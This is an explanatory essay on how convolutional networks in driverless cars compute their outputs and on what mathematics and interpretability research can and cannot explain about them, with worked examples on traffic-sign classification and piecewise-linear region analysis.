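# Explaining the convolutional networks in driverless cars: what mathematics can and cannot offer

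## How does a convolutional network turn a camera image into a driving decision?

A convolutional neural network is a program for analysing images. It passes an image through a stack of layers, and the early layers slide the same small grids of numbers, called filters, across the whole picture. Developers of driverless cars use such networks to pick out lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs in camera images. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers in the filters, using a large collection of examples. Each step of the network's computation is simple, but someone who read every number and redid every multiplication that led it to class a shape as a stopped vehicle could still not have a reason that an engineer or a crash investigator could use. How much of that reason mathematics can supply depends on what the network computes.

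### From pixels to scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers: one brightness value per pixel if the image is grey, three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. A convolutional layer lays a filter over one small patch of the grid, multiplies each number in the filter (a weight) by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and does the same again. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, write the operation as

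I′(x, y) = Σ F(i, j) · I(x + i, y + j)

where I is the image, F the filter, I′ the result, and the sum runs over the positions i, j inside the filter's window. Strictly they call this correlation, and keep the word convolution for a version that flips the filter first. Network engineers ignore the difference, and it does them no harm, since training can just as well arrive at the flipped weights.

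The filter (−1, 0, 1) can be moved one pixel at a time along the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which is dark on the left and bright on the right. Over the first three pixels, the weighted sum is 0. The next two patches, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, each give 1. In the last patch, 1, 1, 1, the −1 and the 1 cancel, so the sum is 0 again. The output is 0, 1, 1, 0, which differs from zero only around the edge, where dark meets bright. Apart from a factor of one half, this filter is the "central difference" that Gammelli and colleagues give for taking the derivative of an image.

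If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the output becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. The response also moves by one pixel. Mathematicians call this behaviour equivariance and can prove it for convolution in general. The network also needs far fewer weights, because the same filter can detect an edge anywhere in the picture.

A full layer adds two things to the sliding sum, a constant b called the bias and a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit):

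output(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j, c) · a(x + i, y + j, c))

Here a is the input to the layer, w holds the filter's weights, and c runs over the input's channels, which are the three colours at the first layer and the outputs of all the previous layer's filters at later ones. ReLU, the max(0, …) part, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. On the bright-to-dark row 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the edge filter gives 0, −1, −1, 0, which ReLU turns into zeros, so after ReLU this filter responds only to dark-to-bright edges. A bias of −0.5 would also remove edges with a brightness step below one half. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, there would be no point in stacking layers, since a chain of linear formulas is equivalent to a single linear formula.

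Between convolutional layers, many networks shrink the grid by pooling, commonly by keeping only the largest value in each small block. With blocks of two, the response 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1. The same response shifted one place to the right, 0, 0, 1, 1, becomes 0, 1. Pooling therefore makes exact position matter less, but it still matters. Only a maximum over the entire row would give 1 in both cases.

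After several rounds of this, each number in the grid depends on a large area of the original picture. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), an interactive teaching tool, describes how early layers usually extract edges and later ones extract features as complex as a car's headlights. The last layers combine these features into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one.

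Suppose a network that classifies signs as either Stop or 60 km/h gives an image a logit of 4 for Stop and 2 for 60 km/h. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or about 0.88, for Stop and 0.12 for 60 km/h. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding ten to both changes nothing. When the difference is close to zero, a small change in either logit can change the network's answer. The 0.88 is a rescaled score rather than a measured chance of being right, because the formula doesn't account for how often the network errs.

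The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark has long been a standard test for this task. *MicronNet* (2018) describes it as having 43 types of sign, with 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing. People average 98.8 percent on it, and the best network in that paper's comparison reached 99.7 percent, so the benchmark stopped being hard years ago. Accuracy can still vary between signs. The convolutional network in *Optimized Detection and Classification on GTRSB* (2024) scored 98.15 percent on Stop signs but 94.44 percent on 60 km/h signs. The benchmark is also easier than driving because each image shows a single sign, while a car's system must first find the sign in the full camera frame.

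### Where the weights come from

Training begins with random weights and a set of labelled images. The network computes its output for an image, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the label. An algorithm called backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus, working backwards through the layers, to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training then adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the procedure with other images many thousands of times.

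Nobody writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian or a stop sign. The labels specify which training images count as Stop, and training adjusts the weights to detect whatever pixel patterns separate those images from the rest. Those patterns could be the sign's eight sides or its letters, but they could also be something that happened to appear with Stop signs in the training set, such as a junction in the background.

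In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA trained a steering network without object labels. The network took an image from one front camera and output a single number, one divided by the turning radius, because the radius itself would be infinite on a straight road. It was trained to match the human driver's steering at each moment in about 72 hours of recorded driving. Human drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so the recordings had few examples of how to recover. The team therefore added views from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated images, each paired with the steering that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds.

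The network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. It had about 250 thousand weights and 27 million connections, so each weight was used in roughly a hundred multiplications per image on average. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

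Bojarski and colleagues plotted the outputs of this network's first two layers for two pictures. The outline of an unpaved road stood out clearly, while a forest produced mostly noise. Nobody had labelled the edges of the road for the network, so they concluded that it had learned to detect useful road features by itself. They may well be right, but two pictures are weak evidence, and an outline visible in an early layer does not establish that the later layers use it to steer.

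### The network's place in the car

Most driving software is a chain of separate parts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into perception, localization, planning and control. The perception module detects what is around the car, usually with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Localization works out where the car is. The planner chooses a route and a path, and a controller follows the path, correcting the steering and speed as the car departs from it.

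In this chain, the sign network is part of the perception module. If the module outputs "Stop sign, 40 metres ahead", the planner produces a path that ends at the line, and the controller brakes. If it outputs "60 km/h" instead, the planner receives only that label, not the image, and the car drives on into the junction unless a map or another sensor contradicts the label.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) find in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that the modular design still predominates, with learned components inside the individual modules. A driverless car has no human driver to read a head-up display, whereas they report that traffic-sign recognition has so far mostly informed a driver through one and has not had decisive control of the vehicle.

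The alternative is to train one system to turn sensor data into driving decisions. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle in 1989. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute its appeal to the weak interfaces between modules. Engineers may tune a perception module to improve detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the compact description it passes on can leave out information the planner needs. End-to-end training adjusts the whole system at once to improve the final driving behaviour.

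Bojarski and colleagues intended the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but they noted that there is no clean break between the two after training. The follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), repeats the point and names the network PilotNet. PilotNet therefore lacks the labels that perception passes to the planner in a modular car, which an investigator could at least look up.

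Newer end-to-end systems have put some structure back. UniAD, which Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, has components for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all trained to improve the plan. On their account, "end-to-end" now means that a system's parts are coupled in training, not that it has no parts. But the car does not necessarily act on the intermediate outputs that people can read. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system used in a driver-assistance product from the company comma.ai. Its network predicts lane lines and road edges only for visualization, and these predictions are not used for steering.

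### Where convolution survives

The main alternative to the convolutional network is the vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An operation called attention then updates each token using information from the others, with weights that depend on the tokens' contents. Distant parts of a scene can affect each other within one layer, whereas a convolutional network with small filters would need many layers.

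Sources disagree on how far transformers have displaced convolution in driving. Abdul Majeed, Meribout and colleagues (2026), in *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU*, call convolutional networks the former standard and hierarchical transformers, which limit attention to local windows, the dominant backbone for driving perception. The backbone turns raw images into features for the rest of the system. One of their examples is UniAD, but the results tables of two other 2026 papers, *CausalDrive* and *FeasibleFlow*, list UniAD with ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network designed in 2015.

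Those tables cover planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real driving scenes, and nearly all of the planners use convolution. In *FeasibleFlow*, ten of the eleven planners use ResNet-34 and one uses a transformer. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026), the six base models include both convolutional networks and transformers. The tables are limited evidence about what cars use, because researchers keep an old backbone partly so that their scores remain comparable. *CausalDrive* gives this reason for its choice.

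Convolution also has a practical advantage in hardware. Abdul Majeed and colleagues worked with an NVIDIA computer for vehicles and robots that has special low-power circuits for convolutional networks. These circuits handle convolution and ReLU directly, but not the large matrix multiplications or the smoother activation function of a typical transformer. Unsupported steps run on the general graphics processor instead, which breaks up the computation and wastes energy. The team had to replace several operations with approximations before their transformer ran well on this hardware. The approximations lowered its F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by about 2 percent.

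Companies' own technical accounts describe systems that combine convolution with transformers. In Comma.ai's driving policy, which is in use on the road, a feature extractor based on FastViT processes the camera images, and a small transformer then combines the last two seconds of features into a desired curvature and acceleration. Convolution does most of the image processing, because FastViT is largely convolutional despite its name. *FastViT* (Vasu, Gabriel and colleagues, 2023) uses convolution to mix information across the image in the first three of its four stages, and uses attention only in the fourth stage of some variants.

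NVIDIA itself has moved much further from PilotNet. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs a driving path and a written reasoning trace. Its default image encoder is a vision transformer. The encoder divides a 448-by-280-pixel image into a grid of 14-pixel patches and condenses them to 160 tokens for the language model. In road tests, the whole system took 99 milliseconds from input to planned path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports 27 transformer blocks in Alpamayo 1's vision encoder and 36 in its language decoder.

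Some developers do not send every decision through a language model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes single-model designs like NVIDIA's from dual systems, in which a vision-language model reasons slowly while a separate planner handles the fast, safety-critical work. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses something close to a dual system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. Both feed a decoder that generates the car's path, and a separate onboard software layer checks that path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive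 Dmitri Dolgov explaining that the fast encoder is for situations such as an object appearing from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter". Waymo does not say in its account whether that encoder uses convolution.

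## What would make such a network explainable, and to whom?

A company that runs a driverless car can read every weight in its sign network. If it stored the camera images, it can also replay any moment of a drive and recompute every intermediate value. Nobody can do this with a human driver's brain. Yet in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) report that neither they nor anyone they know feels they understand how such networks work. They can point to the weights and the elementary operations, but they cannot otherwise say how a trained network tells a cat from a dog.

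The puzzle arises partly because "explain" can mean providing three different things: access to the computation, a mathematical description of it, or a reason. People have access if they can read the weights and rerun the network. A mathematical description is a true general statement about the computation, for instance that a filter's response moves when an edge in the image moves. A reason is a statement that a particular person can use to judge, predict or correct what the car does. The company has access from the start, and mathematicians can use that access to work towards descriptions, but neither access nor a description guarantees a reason.

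Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, use pedestrian detection as an example. An engineer could in principle alter each neuron (a single unit in one of the layers), record the effect on the output, and truthfully report that a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian. Harradon and colleagues consider this report technically correct but a poor explanation, because an arbitrary neuron need not correspond to any human concept. Someone who wants to know whether the pedestrian's head mattered cannot ask that in terms of neurons.

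### Three meanings of transparency

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. He distinguished three notions of transparency, which a convolutional network satisfies to different degrees.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. At one multiplication per second, a person working nonstop would need more than ten months to work through PilotNet's 27 million connections for one image. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability with a multiple-choice quiz on the outputs of formulas, which is a sensible test for a formula that fits on one line. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton notes that a compact neural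 network can be more transparent than a very deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Convolutional networks have this property in their first layer but lose it in later ones. The first layer's filters multiply raw pixels, so their weights can be viewed as small pictures. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) describes 96 such pictures from the image classifier AlexNet, showing slanted edges and pairs of opposing colours. The second layer's filters multiply the outputs of other filters, and pictures of their weights make little sense to a viewer. Even a readable weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether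 the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but he saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows his scheme but applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A convolutional network easily meets that definition, so the term means little unless an author defines it.

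Lipton adds that people have none of these forms of transparency. They explain their actions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the action.

### "Why Stop and not 60?"

People explain things to each other without being transparent, so everyday explanation must work in some other way. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind, they expect one or two causes rather than the complete list, and a good explainer takes account of what the listener already believes. Citing a probability satisfies people less than citing a cause, so "The network gave Stop a score of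 0.88" would be a weak answer even if 0.88 were an accurate estimate of its chance of being right.

Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods, and a user who asks why it labelled one a spider instead of a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but the user doesn't need to hear about those. If the user asks why the program didn't choose octopus, the leg count doesn't distinguish the two, so the answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

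*Explainable AI* (2017) notes that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain "why", because the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases. In the sign network, this is a matter of arithmetic. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features h, so the difference between two logits is

z(Stop) − z(60) = Σ (w(Stop, k) − w(60, k)) · h(k) + b(Stop) − b(60)

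A feature with the same weight for both classes doesn't affect the difference between their logits. Suppose the biases are zero and there are only two features. The first has the value 2 and responds to anything shaped like a sign, with a weight of 1 for both classes. The second has the value 1, with a weight of 2 for Stop and 0 for 60. The logits are then 4 and 2, as in the earlier example. The answer to "Why Stop?" involves both features, but the answer to "Why Stop and not 60?" involves only the second, which accounts for the whole difference between the logits.

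The formula gives an exact answer but not a reason, because it doesn't show whether the second feature responds to the sign itself or to the junction behind it. Miller borrows a useful distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can answer "Why are ball bearings round?" by saying what the roundness is for, but we can answer "Why are planets round?" only by saying how it came about. Engineers can say what ReLU is for, but nobody chose the weights behind the second feature for a purpose, so an investigator has to find out how they came about and what they detect.

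A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the answer. Researchers often confuse it with a contrastive explanation, which addresses why the network gave one answer rather than another. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the distinction blurs with two classes but is real with more. With 43 types of sign, the smallest change that moves the answer away from Stop might produce No Entry, which does not help someone who asked why the answer was not 60. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) raises a worse problem, which is that counterfactual explanations in deep networks produce adversarial examples, images altered in ways that make the network misclassify them but that a person may not notice. An engineer would learn from such an image that the network is fragile,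 but not which features lead it to classify a sign as Stop.

### Faithful and intelligible

An explanation can have either of two properties without the other. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the network's output, and intelligible if its intended user can understand it and use it to predict or correct the system.

Suppose that nearly all the Stop signs in the training images stood at junctions, and that the network's Stop score comes mainly from kerbs and road markings. When the car correctly stops at a junction, the explanation "It recognised the red octagon" is easy to understand but false. Nobody could use a printout of every multiplication, although it would be faithful to what the network computed. The false explanation is more dangerous, because an engineer who believed it would expect the car to stop for a temporary Stop sign at roadworks on a straight road, and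 it might not.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows how a common method can produce such errors. Researchers fit a second, simpler model to imitate the outputs of the first and present it as the explanation. The imitation can agree with the original almost everywhere while using different features. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, an imitation could reproduce the predictions from race and wrongly suggest that the original used it. An imitation of a driving network could likewise use the junction where the network uses the octagon, or the reverse.

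Rudin goes further and writes that explanations "must be wrong", since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model, and the original would then be unnecessary. This argument is convincing for explanations that imitate the whole model, but it doesn't hold for those that answer a narrower question. In the two-feature example, the statement that the second feature supplied the whole difference is exactly true of that image and much shorter than the network.

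Lipton describes how training a model to give plausible explanations can also produce unfaithful ones. In one system, a first model chose actions in a game and a second learned to explain the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. This training did not ensure that the explanations described what the first model did. The same doubt applies to Alpamayo-R1's written reasoning traces.

### Five people with different uses for an explanation

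Hussain, Hussain and Hossain (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the autonomous car to discuss who needs explanations. They say end users want to know the logic behind a decision and whether they can challenge it. Engineers ask about the objective, the training data and the consequences of a malfunction, and they want to trace an output to the system's internal states. With a driverless car, people's needs differ largely because they can take different actions next.

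| Person | Typical question | What the person does with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why did we brake just now? | Relaxes, complains or stops using the service |
| Safety driver | When is it likely to miss a sign? | Watches more closely and takes over in time |
| Engineer | Which feature misled it, and which training images are to blame? | Changes the data or the network and tests again |
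| Crash investigator | Would it have stopped if the sign had been clean? | Establishes a cause and recommends a remedy |
| Regulator | In which conditions does it fail, and how do we know? | Approves, restricts or recalls the system |

A safety driver has no time to read an explanation as the car approaches a junction, but can use a rule learned beforehand, such as "it misses signs in low sun". Lipton remarks that trust may depend on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing control to the network does little harm if it fails where people also fail. But if it fails on signs that any person would read correctly, a human supervisor remains useful, provided the supervisor knows roughly where to expect those errors.

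The passenger needs a short explanation and cannot check whether it is true, so somebody else must already have checked it. The investigator can spend months on one event and usually asks a counterfactual question. Harradon and colleagues give the example of asking how probable it is that the car would have turned right if no pedestrian had been in the image.

Explanations of individual decisions, however many, may not be enough for a regulator. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires a functional understanding of how the trained system works as a whole, which the usual divide-and-conquer methods fail to provide. Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation is useful to anyone else.

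### Does anyone need to understand the trained network?

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, separate the task of clarifying what interpretability is from that of explaining why it is valuable. Much of the disagreement is about its value and whether it can be achieved at all.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a compact description of a trained network exists. They point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose, while nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Image recognition looks more like Go, because most of what a network needs to know comes from a complicated world. In 2019, they reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. They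 recommend understanding networks through their architecture, loss function and learning rule, which fit in a few pages of code.

They allow that someone may yet find a good description. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) is more hopeful, because only certain sets of weights perform well on real images, and those sets may share properties that would give a shorter description. Their advice has a more direct problem for a driving network. The same code could produce a network that detects octagons or one that detects junctions, depending on the training images, so an engineer cannot learn from the code which of the two is in the car. And an investigator who wants to know why the network classified one image as 60 does not need a short description of the whole network.

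Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can understand from the beginning. She disputes the belief that such models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve their predictions. She also reports that a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system with more than 130 inputs.

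These are strong cases, but their data came with meaningful features such as age, while a camera supplies brightness values. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she maintains that designers can build some forms of it into a vision network without losing accuracy. She writes that she has never met a high-stakes application that required a black box, and the fields she lists are healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Driving is a harder test of her position, because an interpretable detector that missed more pedestrians than an opaque one would be difficult to defend.

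The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a black-box problem to solve. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to other ends, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, quotes her comparing a causal account of a network to a person who answers a question by describing which neurons are firing. Will Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, responds to the complaint about meaning by defining transparency, interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding, a concept philosophers have already studied at length.

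If the ultimate goal is a car that drives safely, the obvious direct method is to test it. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* examines a similar approach in medicine, called reliabilism. Grote holds that opacity is a problem insofar as it undermines particular purposes, such as ensuring that a model still works beyond the data used to develop it. Testing is weakest at ensuring this. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction matched the records because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, and testing on more records of the same kind would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

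A sign network that relies on junctions would likewise pass any test in which every Stop sign stands at a junction. A tester who suspected the problem could expose it with a few photographs of signs on straight roads. So testing can do much of what Krishnan wants, but someone first has to think of the right test, and explanations are one source of ideas for what to test.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks what scientists can learn about the world from a model they do not fully understand. She argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models. She compares two equally opaque image classifiers. One identifies melanoma, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The other guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, with 91 percent accuracy for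 men when it had five images of each person. Its developers hoped it would support a hormonal theory of orientation, but it also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that only the first classifier can help people understand its subject.

Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, reexamines Sullivan's analogy between these systems and scientific toy models, and treats them instead as phenomenological models, which capture a pattern without giving its mechanism. For road signs, the evidence linking a red octagon to the duty to stop could hardly be better, since the law fixes the link. But this evidence supports trust in the network only if the network responds to the octagon, and checking that requires learning something about the network. Sullivan accepts part of this, noting that developers need checks to rule out proxies, such as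 a snowy background in a classifier that separates dogs from wolves. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that a greater risk from error, which is high for a car at a junction, calls for both more validation against the world and more transparency inside the model.

### Three tests for an explanation

Suppose an engineer suggests that the network chose Stop rather than 60 because of the sign's eight-sided outline. Three tests apply to this explanation, and to any theorem, heatmap or formal proof offered as one.

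The engineer can test whether the explanation is faithful by rounding off the sign's corners in the image, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the gap between the logits shrinks. It is better to intervene inside the network as well, because two quite different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a method that systematically changes internal components and scores how well a proposed high-level account fits the effects.

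An explanation is intelligible if the person who needs it can use it, for example to answer questions about the system correctly, as in the quiz on formulas. The engineer's sense that it is clear is weak evidence of this, because an explanation that works for the engineer may fail for the safety driver.

An explanation should predict how the network behaves on new inputs. If the network recognises a Stop sign by its outline, it should still classify the sign as Stop when the lettering is faded or the road is straight. The engineer should write these predictions down before running the network. An explanation that is true of one image may not help with the next, and Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different heatmap. Ordinary test images are not enough to check an explanation, because an imitation of the network can predict its output on them well while using the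 wrong features. It is more informative to test images on which rival explanations disagree, such as a Stop sign far from any junction or a junction with no sign.

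## Can the network's exact formula serve as an explanation?

The network's full formula describes it exactly but is no shorter than the network itself. For a single image, however, an engineer who knows which ReLU units are on (passing a positive number along) and which are off (giving zero) can reduce the formula for each logit to a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

### A network with two pixels

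Suppose an image has two pixels, x1 and x2, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a network computes the score

s = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

For the image (0.8, 0.4), the first unit receives 0.4 and the second 0.2. Both are on, so the score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the formula simplifies to 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = x1 − 3·x2 + 1. For the darker image (0.5, 0.4), the second unit receives −0.1 and turns off. The score is then 0.2 and the formula is 2·x1 − 2·x2.

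The first unit switches along the line x1 = x2 and the second along x1 + x2 = 1. These lines are the diagonals of the square that contains every possible image, so they cut it into four triangles. Each triangle is a linear region, with one formula throughout.

| Units on | Part of the square (x1 across, x2 up) | Formula for s |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Right | x1 − 3·x2 + 1 |
| First only | Bottom | 2·x1 − 2·x2 |
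| Second only | Top | 1 − x1 − x2 |
| Neither | Left | 0 |

Where two triangles meet, their formulas give the same score, so the score never jumps, but their weights differ. With x2 fixed at 0.4, brightening x1 from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the score by 0.2, while going from 0.6 to 0.7 raises it by only 0.1. In the top triangle, brightening x1 lowers the score. The first pixel's effect can be calculated exactly for each image, but no single value holds for all images.

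The same thing happens in a network of any size. A convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias. ReLU then multiplies each result by 1 or 0, which is the same as multiplying by a matrix D with ones and zeros on its diagonal. With three layers of weights, the logits are

f(x) = A x + b, where A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 and b = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3

The weights do not change after training, so A and b depend on the image only through the ones and zeros in D1 and D2. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear or, more strictly, piecewise affine because of the constant b.

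Pooling fits the same scheme. Average pooling is a weighted sum, and max pooling can be written with a few more ReLU units, since the larger of p and q equals q + ReLU(p − q). In *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023) also classify skip connections as piecewise linear, along with batch normalization once training is over. Softmax is not piecewise linear, but it comes after the logits and doesn't change which of them is largest.

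The difference between the logits for Stop and 60 is therefore also a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. For any one image, an engineer can answer "Why Stop and not 60?" exactly, in terms of the pixel values the camera recorded.

### Splines and templates

A spline is a function made of simple pieces that join at their edges. Fitting one to data is usually awkward because someone has to choose where the pieces meet. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, built their theory of deep networks on a kind of spline that avoids this difficulty, the max-affine spline:

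s(x) = the largest of a1·x + b1, a2·x + b2, …, aR·x + bR

Two pieces meet wherever two of these formulas tie for largest, so the slopes and constants determine the boundaries. The simplest case is ReLU, which outputs the larger of 0 and its input u. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that a layer with ReLU or max pooling is a set of max-affine splines, one for each output, and that many convolutional networks are chains of these layers. The graph of a single max-affine spline can only bend upwards, but they also proved that a chain of two or more layers doesn't have this restriction and can approximate any function.

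Their theory interprets the rows of the matrix A as templates. The row that produces the Stop logit has one weight per pixel, so it can be viewed as a picture of the same size as the image. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results measures how well they match. A classical matched filter detects a known signal in the same way, but it always uses the same template, whereas the network constructs a new one for each linear region.

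Balestriero and Baraniuk applied this idea to training by adding a penalty that pushes the templates for different classes to be orthogonal, so that they overlap as little as possible. They report significantly better classification on three standard image collections without any change to the architecture. So the templates affect how well a network works, but this result is no evidence that a person can read them.

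*On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, a later overview by Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), describes how the regions arise. Each unit in the first layer switches along a flat surface in the space of images. A unit in the second layer also switches along a flat surface, but only in the space of first-layer outputs. In the space of images, that surface folds wherever it crosses a first-layer surface. The decision boundary between two classes is a single flat surface folded at many such crossings.

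The two-pixel network has one fold. Suppose it answers Stop whenever the score exceeds 0.1. In the bottom triangle, the decision boundary is the line x2 = x1 − 0.05. At the point (0.525, 0.475), the second unit turns on, and the boundary continues at a third of its former slope. Balestriero and colleagues report that the formulas for the folds become unwieldy in networks with more than two layers. They also note that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, which limits its use for the newer driving systems.

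The regions have one advantage over the raw weights. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) point out in *SplineCam* that different weights can produce exactly the same network function. For instance, 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) equals ReLU(2·x1 − 2·x2). Someone comparing the weights of two such networks might wrongly conclude that they behave differently, whereas the networks' local formulas would be identical.

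### How many regions are there?

If n flat surfaces cut a space of d dimensions, the number of pieces is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Two lines in a plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pieces, as in the example. When there are no more surfaces than dimensions, the sum is 2ⁿ, which means that every combination of on and off is possible. A layer of 784 units reading a 28-by-28 image could therefore have up to 2⁷⁸⁴ regions, or about 10²³⁶.

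Later layers cut these regions up further, and the maximum number grows exponentially with the number of layers, though the typical number can be far lower. Goujon and colleagues also studied networks with random weights and counted the regions along a line through the input space. Under fairly mild assumptions, the expected number grows at most in proportion to the depth, the width and the number of pieces in the activation function. If trained networks behave similarly, an image of a clean sign that fades into one of a dirty sign passes through many formulas, but not an astronomical number.

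*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counted the regions of small trained networks exactly. Its counts for a single layer of 64 units compare with the theoretical maximum as follows.

| Inputs | Regions found by Wei and colleagues | Largest possible number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 742 | 2,081 |
| 3 | 15,800 | 43,745 |
| 4 | 188,312 | 679,121 |
| 5 | 2,149,855 | 8,303,633 |

The trained layers had between 26 and 36 percent of the maximum number of regions. Part of the shortfall arises because Wei and colleagues counted only regions inside a box from −1 to 1 in each input, and some of the surfaces cross outside it. Adding layers had an irregular effect. With three inputs and 16 units per layer, each added layer roughly tripled the count, from 1,077 with two layers to 3,505 with three and 10,524 with four. But with 32 units per layer, the fourth layer raised it only from 96,551 to 102,922.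 Even so, one modest layer with five inputs has over two million regions, and a camera image has far more inputs.

### What the software can compute

Finding the formula for one image is easy. An engineer runs the network, records which units are on and multiplies the matrices. Mapping the regions around the image is much harder, and the two main tools for doing so each involve a trade-off.

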